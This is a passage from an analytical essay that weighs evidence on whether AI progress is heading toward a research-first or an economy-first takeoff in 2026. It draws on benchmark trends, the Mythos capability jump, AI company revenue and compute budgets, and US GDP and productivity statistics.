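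The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The horizons could plausibly be 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR had given the hardest tasks to its best programmers, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

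Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models' horizons passed through most of this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, which had a horizon of 40 minutes. Part of the speed-up that METR measured around that time may therefore come from using task length as the scale. Probably not all of it does, because the ECI method does not use human task times and still finds a speed-up in 2024.

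### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Scores on the company's own version of the ECI had been rising along a nearly straight line, and Mythos scored well above that line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up for two possible dates when the trend changed.

| Model at which the trend breaks | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
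|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The two models came out less than three months apart. Moving the break hardly changes the earlier slope, which is based on many models. But with the later date, the second slope depends almost entirely on the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Read roughly from the chart, this step is 8 points in two months, or 48 points a year, somewhat below Anthropic's fitted slope. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the rate would have been 24 points a year.

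The two estimates lead to very different forecasts. If METR's time horizon had been doubling every three months and its growth sped up in proportion, it would double every 1.6 months on the lower estimate and every three weeks on the higher one. Nine days after Mythos, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, whose score fit the old trend. This was some evidence against a general speed-up, but Anthropic had probably done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos could help.

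Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered four explanations for the jump. First, Mythos could be a fluke, or Anthropic could be catching up with competitors on the index. Second, the company might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount that it couldn't sustain; Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much larger model. Third, AI might have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes, that help with tasks of any length. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd favoured the first two, partly because the help researchers were getting from earlier models seemed too small to account for the jump.

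Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify and attributed those gains to human research, but it kept the details secret. If Anthropic is right, even the 4.28-fold estimate would not have been a sign of a research-first takeoff, because AI did not cause the jump.

Todd also reported an outside estimate that put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's public index. A reader pointed out that it was converted from Anthropic's own scores, so it was not independent evidence. Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's earlier models, but the estimate compared it with the whole industry's trend, which would have put the next leading model in roughly the same place. By October there were more models to fit a trend line to, and METR's assessment with internal data gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, close to the lower of the April estimates.

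### Mathematics and paid work

The overall trend doesn't show which skills are improving, so an observer also has to compare different kinds of test. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98 percent on Tier 4 and 99.9 percent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, so neither test can now register further acceleration.

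Scores on tests of paid work started lower. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

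The scores alone don't show whether AI capability rose faster in mathematics or in freelance work. In the ECI formula, a gain in capability multiplies the odds of success by a factor that depends on the test's slope, α. The odds rose about 930-fold on FrontierMath, from 1:19 to 49:1, and about 27-fold on the Remote Labor Index. The logarithm of 930 is roughly twice that of 27, so if α were the same for both tests, capability would have risen about twice as far in mathematics. But if the freelance projects vary more in difficulty, their α is lower, and if it were half as large, the two gains would be roughly equal.

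Freelance projects usually come with a brief and end in a finished product, whereas employees often have to work out what is worth doing. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its staff. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, even though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in an AI researcher choosing between competing results.

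METR found a similar weakness when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But progress on checkable tasks remained exponential.

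*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark results with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmarks implied task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark figures are extrapolated from ECI scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

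An agent that matches professionals on two fifths of freelance projects has fairly broad skills, so progress has not been narrow in the strict sense of the theory, in which AI improves algorithms and little else. Models still lack judgement about which problem to work on and whether a result is good. Managers and AI researchers both need this judgement, so its absence makes it harder to fully automate research as well as office work.

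The results don't fit either ordering neatly. In an economy-first takeoff, skill at paid work would rise well before the general trend steepens, but both happened in 2026. Scores on the Remote Labor Index also rose more than they would in a purely narrow acceleration. Scores from two dates can't show whether progress on freelance work is speeding up, so scores on the same projects over the next year or two will be more informative than the first jump.

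### The gap between internal and released models

All these tests would miss a surge in the capability of models that a company kept to itself. A constant delay before release is only a small problem, because if a company releases every model three months after its staff start using it, the public trend has the same slope as the internal one and lags it by three months.

A growing delay can hide an acceleration completely. If a company's internal scores start rising by 30 points a year instead of 15, but it lengthens the delay by half a month every month, its public models still improve by 15 points a year. After a year, the gap between its best internal and public models has grown by 15 points. Conversely, if a company cuts its delay from six months to three over a three-month period, it releases six months of progress in half the time, so its public trend steepens even if its research hasn't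 sped up.

METR's data on Anthropic show both small and important gaps between unreleased and public models. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones, and that the scores in each pair differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. Entirely new models made more difference, and Mowshowitz reports that adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

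Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Twenty gave clear answers on whether companies would release models that could substantially speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments.

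The most common reason for withholding a model, which came up in 12 interviews, was that releasing it would also help competitors. In ten interviews, researchers mentioned scarce computing power, since chips that serve customers can't run automated researchers at the same time. One researcher thought $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. In six interviews, researchers raised security concerns, including the risk that rivals would train their own models on a released model's answers. A company could also train a large model, use it to teach a smaller one and sell only the smaller one, so outsiders would be testing the weaker model.

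The main argument against expecting secrecy is that AI companies need revenue and investment, a point raised in ten interviews. The founder of a start-up said that people overrate the chance of secrecy because AI companies have to show growth to raise billions of dollars every year. The interviews don't show how common each view is in the field, because Field and colleagues, who invited 182 researchers, found many of their participants through papers on self-improving AI or through other participants.

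If these arguments are right, companies would have more reason to withhold models as AI gets better at research, which is when public tests would matter most for spotting a research-first takeoff. Companies could reduce this problem without releasing the models by publishing each model's score and the date staff began using it.

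## Company revenue and spending on computing power

A company can keep its best model away from public tests, but it still has to pay for the chips that train and run it. Research-first and economy-first takeoffs both need a lot of computing power, so observers can learn more about which is happening from who pays for the chips and what the companies use them for than from heavy spending alone.

Investors pay for what they expect AI to do, so a company that spends their money on research can run the research loop before AI is useful to many people. A company that funds itself from sales and uses most of its chips to serve customers is part of the economic loop. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading independent AI companies, fit neither description in 2026. Customers cover nearly all of Anthropic's running costs, but it uses most of its computing power for research. OpenAI still depends on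 investors for about half of its spending.

### From customers to chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), they rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The cloud companies build data centres and fill them with chips, many from Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker. The AI companies divide the computing power they rent between research and customers.

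The revenues of AI companies, cloud companies and chipmakers overlap. Suppose customers pay an AI company $100, the AI company pays a cloud company $60, and the cloud company spends $40 on chips. The three companies report $200 of revenue in total, but customers have spent only $100. Cloud companies also order chips long before anyone uses them, so chip sales partly reflect the demand those companies expect.

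On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and about 93 percent of it came from data centres (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Its data-centre sales were about four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter. Many of the chips Nvidia sold went to other users. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute.

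In May, Epoch AI estimated that capital spending on AI was close to $1 trillion a year, most of it by the large cloud companies. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue of $108 billion a year. Some gap is expected, because data centres last for years and cloud companies have other AI customers, but this one is so wide that the construction boom must still depend largely on expected demand and on profits from the cloud companies' other businesses.

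### How much customers pay

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company's filing for its share sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Most of this revenue came from customers who pay by the token, so it tracks actual use more closely than subscription revenue would (MarketWatch, 2026, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*). OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent from the previous quarter to $10 billion (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), also gives OpenAI's adjusted operating margin, which is its operating profit or loss as a percentage of revenue, excluding certain costs such as pay in shares.

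| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Growth since a year earlier | 2.6-fold | 12-fold |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Revenue as a share of adjusted costs | 48% | 118% |

The last row is calculated from the margins. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar it earned, which means it spent $2.09 and customers covered 48 percent of its spending. In the second quarter they covered 40 percent. For 2025, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, so customers covered 38 percent on a slightly different measure. OpenAI's losses are still growing in dollars, but its revenue is growing faster.

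Anthropic's finances changed more abruptly. The company lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. In the first nine months of 2026, the business brought in $6.6 billion more cash than it used, according to the research firm Sacra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion of it. If donation-matching charges and pay in shares count as costs, Anthropic's revenue covered 97 percent of its operating costs in the third quarter.

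In September, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that investors finance most of what AI companies spend. This is no longer true of Anthropic and is only about half true of OpenAI. The economic loop is therefore well established at the level of a single company, though this is little evidence about the wider economy.

The two companies' accounts aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a partner sells $100 of access and keeps $20, the first method adds $100 to revenue and the second adds $80. Annualised revenue, usually a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, should be read with even more care. In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

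Todd's favourite benchmark is revenue, which he considers the hardest to game because customers have to pay. By his count, the combined revenue of the frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep its pace or slow to OpenAI's.

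The third-quarter results are provisional evidence that revenue growth wasn't accelerating in the months when Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic grew by nearly half, which compounds to a little under fivefold a year. OpenAI's growth sped up, Anthropic's slowed down, and their combined growth returned to roughly its 2025 rate, which is still extremely fast.

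### Research or customers

The best-documented breakdown of compute spending is two years old. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and about $2 billion on running models for customers. Of the research and development spending, only about $500 million went to final training runs of models OpenAI released, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. The estimate relies on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. It also excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI later found that final training runs also account for a minority of research compute at other companies.

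In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and customers, according to Epoch AI. The research share fell from about 70 percent to 50, but Epoch AI reports that projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If it splits this evenly again, research will get about $25 billion. The share going to research can therefore fall in a year when the research loop gets far more compute.

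Anthropic leans more towards research. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Its revenue over the same six months was $16.3 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Customers therefore paid more than five times the compute cost of serving them, and the surplus paid for research. The money comes from ordinary businesses, as in an economy-first takeoff, but most of the compute is used to develop the next model.

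The companies describe using revenue to fund research as their strategy. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), writes that revenue from growing use funds the next generation of research and infrastructure. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", by which the company means AI that improves AI, and notes its warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Customer funding therefore doesn't show that a company expects the economy to change first.

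Annual figures may also miss a sudden change in how a company uses its chips. In August 2026, new security rules restricted research on OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI reported that, within a week, it cut the chips assigned to those models by 59 percent in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, and that other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. These chips stayed within research. Moving chips from customers to research would be harder, because customers would notice slower service or tighter limits, but it wouldn't require a new data centre.

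Spending can also rise without much extra compute. Anthropic's compute bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, about $5 billion of it for short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Chip rental prices have usually fallen about 30 percent a year, but Todd reported that they rose 30 percent over four months in early 2026. He estimates that a chip renting for $2 an hour can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI becomes as good as a remote office worker, the rent could approach that worker's wage, about $50 an hour. Rising prices would be consistent with either a research-first or an economy-first takeoff, since customers and AI researchers compete for the same chips.

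Electrical power is a steadier measure of quantity. OpenAI's data centres used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. After allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in those two years.

### AI researchers inside the research budget

An observer who assumed that all inference served customers would miss the shift of chips to AI researchers that a research-first takeoff depends on.

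OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of that model, reports that the share of research compute spent on running coding models for the company's own staff grew 100-fold over the previous six months. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. If it rose from 0.05 to 5 percent, nearly all research compute still goes to training and experiments. If it rose from 0.5 to 50 percent, the company has reorganised its research around AI workers. OpenAI didn't publish the starting share, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

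Internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew only about 22-fold in the same period. The two figures may cover different teams, but the gap suggests that each token took more computing power, perhaps because staff had switched to larger models. OpenAI cautions that these figures don't measure research progress.

The absolute share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers would be worth publishing because Cunningham and colleagues connect it to the strength of the research loop. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, this share equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to the number of AI researchers. For example, if the share is 10 percent, 1 percent more AI researchers adds about 0.1 percent to research effort. Research effort also depends on the quality of the AI researchers. Older estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that one more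 point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers.

In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point adds at least 15 percent to research effort. At the high estimate, this requires AI researchers to take up half of the research budget (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). At the low estimate, it requires all of it. These thresholds are shaky because the range of estimates combines two older studies that used different tasks and models, and because companies may not divide their budgets efficiently. But while staff, experiments and training take most of the money, the loop is probably not sustaining itself, even if the AI share has grown quickly from a tiny base.

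### Revenue as a forecasting input

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the AI Futures Project's August forecast, uses revenue to estimate when AI will automate coding. It defines this milestone, the Automated Coder, as an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The date depends on how much effective compute such a system needs, which nobody can observe in advance. The original method estimated that amount from METR's time horizons. The August version adds two alternatives, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

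Their preferred method extrapolates from the speed-up. In a simplified version with Kokotajlo's central estimates, AI makes engineers twice as fast today, and an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The model tracks the speed-up minus one, which therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings. At five months per doubling, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

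Revenue can play a similar role, as an example with some invented numbers shows. Suppose coding would be automated by the time the leading company's revenue reached $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow about 15-fold. That would take 21 months at the third quarter's growth rate, or 29 months if revenue only tripled each year. At the faster rate, revenue would reach $3 trillion eight or nine months after reaching $1 trillion, so even a threefold error in the threshold would move the date by less than a year.

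Lifland and colleagues were surprised to find that all three methods give similar dates for the Automated Coder, and they call the agreement somewhat encouraging. It would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but all three extrapolate from the same few years of progress and feed into the same model. After weighing the three methods, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

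Revenue also depends on factors besides capability, such as competition, the supply of chips and how much of AI's value the companies manage to charge for. If a company kept its best coding model for its own research, revenue would lag behind capability and the forecast would be too late. If sales boomed because AI was good at customer service, the forecast would be too early, since revenue might reach the threshold before AI could replace the engineers.

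### Whether a research-first takeoff would leave revenue flat

In the purest research-first case, revenue would hardly grow because the company would have little new to sell. Either its AI would be good at improving algorithms and bad at nearly everything else, or the company would keep its best models and chips for itself.

This hasn't happened so far. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew roughly fivefold in a year, from about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic, which has the best public evidence of faster research, also grew its sales faster. It had once forecast revenue of at most $18 billion for 2026, according to Muppidi, in *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*, but it took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026).

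The most likely reason is that AI research consists largely of programming, which many businesses also pay for. Landymore attributes Anthropic's lead among corporate customers to its coding tools. A skill that makes up a small part of the economy can still support a very large company, so fast revenue growth is weak evidence against a research-first takeoff.

Fast growth also doesn't show that the economy is changing first, because sales started from such a low base. Even if all the two companies' customers were American, revenue of $108 billion a year would be only about 0.35 percent of US GDP. But if revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach $540 billion after one year and $2.7 trillion after two, nearly 9 percent of the US economy. Anyone who expects capabilities to surge while the economy looks ordinary should therefore expect the surge within about two years, or else expect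 sales growth to slow sharply.

A weaker version of the flat-revenue prediction may still hold. Sales could grow quickly until the company judged that its chips were worth more for research than for serving customers. Revenue growth would then slow while spending on compute kept rising.

Anthropic's third quarter looked a little like this. Revenue growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent, while the compute bill rose by about 77 percent, judging by the ratios of revenue to compute that Sacra reports. But there are more ordinary explanations. Expensive short-term capacity made up half the bill, and price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue, according to Nolan. Mowshowitz adds that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and that OpenAI had released an impressive competing model. Knowing how Anthropic divided its compute that quarter would help to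 show which explanation is right, but the published figures cover only the first half of the year.

### What could stop the reinvestment

Electricity may become the first limit. If OpenAI kept tripling its electricity use every year, it would need about 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028, enough for roughly 40 million average American homes. Local opposition makes sites for data centres harder to find. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026).

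The size of the economy also limits spending on compute. The leading developers can expand for a while by taking a larger share of existing AI compute, but later they will need total construction to speed up. With spending already near $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI thinks this would require dramatic economic changes. If spending doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion after three years, about a quarter of the present US economy. Investors would be unlikely to provide that much unless AI had started to raise output substantially, so continued growth in compute would eventually depend on the economic loop. Otherwise, developers would face what Cunningham and colleagues call "running out of GDP".

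Finance could fail sooner. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. AdValorem reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and that Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the total before the end of 2030. About $214 billion depends on conditions or on contracts that can be ended early. The $69.8 billion slightly exceeds a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time.

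These debts discourage Anthropic from taking chips away from customers but don't rule it out. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. With no revenue, that would cover the coming year's commitments and its other running costs for roughly a year and a half, if both continued at the same rate. On Chan and colleagues' central numbers, a research loop could reach ten times its original pace in that time. A company confident of such a surge could therefore pay for most of it from its reserves.

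## Output and productivity statistics

Company spending on chips and data centres shows up in the national accounts within months. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, partly because of the AI building boom (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). An economy-first takeoff would produce growth from people using AI, but the productivity figures for late 2026 show little of it, so the faster growth should not be taken as the start of such a takeoff.

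### Two routes into GDP

AI first enters GDP as investment. When a cloud company builds a data centre, statisticians count the cost straight away, even if the servers later stand idle. AI adds to GDP again later, when it raises its users' output per hour. A law firm, for example, can handle more cases with the same staff, but only after it has worked out how to use AI well.

Investment raises growth only while it is rising. If spending on data centres in a $31 trillion economy goes from $300 billion one year to $600 billion the next, all of it on domestic goods and labour, the increase adds about 1 percent to GDP in the second year. If spending then stays at $600 billion, it adds nothing to growth in the third year, and if it falls back to $300 billion, the drop takes about 1 percent off GDP.

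A productivity gain lasts as long as people keep using the better method, and the extra output can pay for more chips. An economy-first takeoff predicts this kind of growth, because only this kind closes the economic loop. A construction boom could occur under either ordering, since both need data centres.

Imports complicate the first route, because GDP covers only what a country produces. Suppose a US company pays $100,000 for a server, and $80,000 of that goes to factories abroad. Investment rises by $100,000, statisticians subtract $80,000 of imports, and GDP rises by $20,000. The subtraction only removes foreign production that the investment figure includes, so the import doesn't shrink the economy. The $80,000 counts towards the GDP of the countries that made the parts.

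These subtractions are large. AI-related products made up 23 percent of all US imports in 2025, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Trade of all kinds took 3.2 percentage points off growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 牛's *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (2026).

### How much growth came from AI investment

National accounts don't list AI investment separately, so economists have to choose which kinds of investment to count. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the US Federal Reserve Board, adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Axios reports that, by this measure, AI contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent total growth in the first quarter of 2026. If the paper had not subtracted 0.45 points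 for net imports, AI would seem to account for more than half of the growth.

Estimates of AI's share of GDP growth in 2025 range from almost none to almost all. Gizmodo reports figures from Jason Furman of Harvard, Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026) explains the St. Louis Fed's approach. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated the share for the year to the second quarter of 2026 in several ways.

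| Period | Estimate by | Investment counted | Share of US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman | Information processing equipment and software | 92% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | St. Louis Fed | AI-related investment | 39% |
| All of 2025 | Hatzius | AI investment | "basically zero" |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | Software, data centres, power and computers, less net imports | 35% |
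| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | All information processing, software and data centres | 50% |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | Computers and software, less net imports | 36% |

The estimates differ partly because they treat imports differently and partly because they are quoted as a share of growth, which can be huge when growth is small. In the fourth quarter of 2025 the economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.2 percent, so a contribution of 0.7 percentage points would have been 350 percent of growth. For 2026, the share is slightly over a third in the two estimates that subtract imports. Even that is probably too high for AI alone, because the categories include ordinary office computers and software unrelated to AI.

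These figures also don't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Data centres compete with other projects for builders and finance, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that they crowded out home building in the third quarter. But hopes for AI have also raised share prices, and people who feel richer spend more. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth stayed flat in 2026, GDP growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower. Both this spending and data centre construction depend on what investors expect of AI.

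The boom was still accelerating in the third quarter. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that, in the government's first estimate, investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in information processing equipment and 9.6 percent in software. That estimate put overall growth at 3.4 percent, which the government raised to 4.3 percent four weeks later. The revision of 0.9 percentage points was larger than AI's entire estimated contribution to growth in the first quarter.

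### How much productivity gains add

For the second route, economists use a simple rule. If AI makes some work cheaper, then

gain in output ≈ share of the economy affected × cost saving

Programming is a good test because it is the AI skill that has improved most and matters most to AI research. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP (Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, 2026). In March, Anthropic's research staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If everyone who makes software became that much more productive, the same work would cost 75 percent less, ignoring the price of the AI. Output would rise by 0.02 × 0.75, or 1.5 percent. Spread over three years, that would add half a percentage point to annual growth during those years only.

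These inputs are generous because Anthropic thought its staff's estimate was somewhat too high and most software companies use AI less intensively. Even with them, growth would look fairly ordinary during a revolution in programming. To raise output by 10 percent, AI would have to cut costs by 30 percent across a third of the economy, roughly the share that Jones and Tonetti attribute to all cognitive work.

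Surveys of AI use can make the affected share look bigger than it is. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year before. But a worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. The share in the rule depends on how much people use AI as well as how many use it, and the saving depends on how much AI helps with each task.

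Published forecasts disagree because of such inputs. Jones and Tonetti cite one by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade to growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. The higher figure would be a big improvement by the standards of recent decades, but far below the growth an economy-first takeoff would eventually bring.

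### What the productivity figures show

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and slightly above the 1988 to 2022 average of 1.9 percent a year.

The economy's 4.3 percent growth rate is higher than productivity growth because the two figures cover different periods. The economy grew by about 1.1 percent between the second and third quarters, which would amount to 4.3 percent if that pace continued for a year. Growth was slower in the three quarters before, at annual rates of 0.2, 2.1 and 2.2 percent. Output therefore rose by about 2.2 percent over the four quarters, nearly the same as productivity.

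In early 2026, some economists thought AI had begun to show up in the statistics. In February, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, described a "productivity revival" and a shift from experimenting with AI to relying on it (Fortune, 2026). Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had found no sign of AI in the aggregate data, but changed position in March after a large upward revision.

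Average productivity can also rise without any worker becoming more productive. The Economist pointed out that tighter immigration policy had removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. Suppose eight workers each produce $100 an hour and two produce $50, for an average of $90. If those two leave, the average rises 11 percent to $100, even though total output falls from $900 to $800 an hour.

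To separate AI from such effects, Soto and colleagues group industries by their exposure to AI and compare the groups. Information, finance and professional services are in the high-exposure group, and construction, transport and hospitality are in the low one. If AI were driving productivity, the gap between these groups should widen. Productivity has grown faster in the exposed industries, but as of July the trends in all the groups had been fairly steady, which suggests that the difference comes mostly from something older than AI.

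*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Their answers rule out a large gain in most firms, but an executive could easily miss a gain of 1 percent. If firms were of equal size and productivity rose by 10 percent in one in ten of them and not in the rest, the overall gain would still be 1 percent. Brynjolfsson has described a similar pattern, in which many businesses make minimal use of AI while a small group of "power users" hand whole processes to AI agents.

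### Delays and the productivity J-curve

Very capable AI could leave productivity figures almost unchanged for years. One reason is the diffusion lag. Soto and colleagues note that AI tools consistently speed up individual tasks in experiments, but a firm gains much less if the work then waits for something else. If AI halves the time it takes to draft a contract but the client still needs three weeks to approve it, the deal closes only slightly sooner. Firms also have to reorganise work around AI, which can be expensive.

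The reorganisation itself can make productivity look worse, which economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sales of $10 million. Ten of them stop their usual work for a year to redesign the firm's processes around AI, and sales fall to $9 million. Statisticians see the same hours and 10 percent less output. They count a new office building as investment, but mostly don't count the redesign, although the firm is giving up $1 million of sales to get it.

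When the ten return to their usual work, the new processes let the firm sell $11 million. Measured productivity is then 22 percent above its low point, although the real improvement since the start is 10 percent. Because of this J-curve, measured productivity at first understates how useful AI is and later overstates it.

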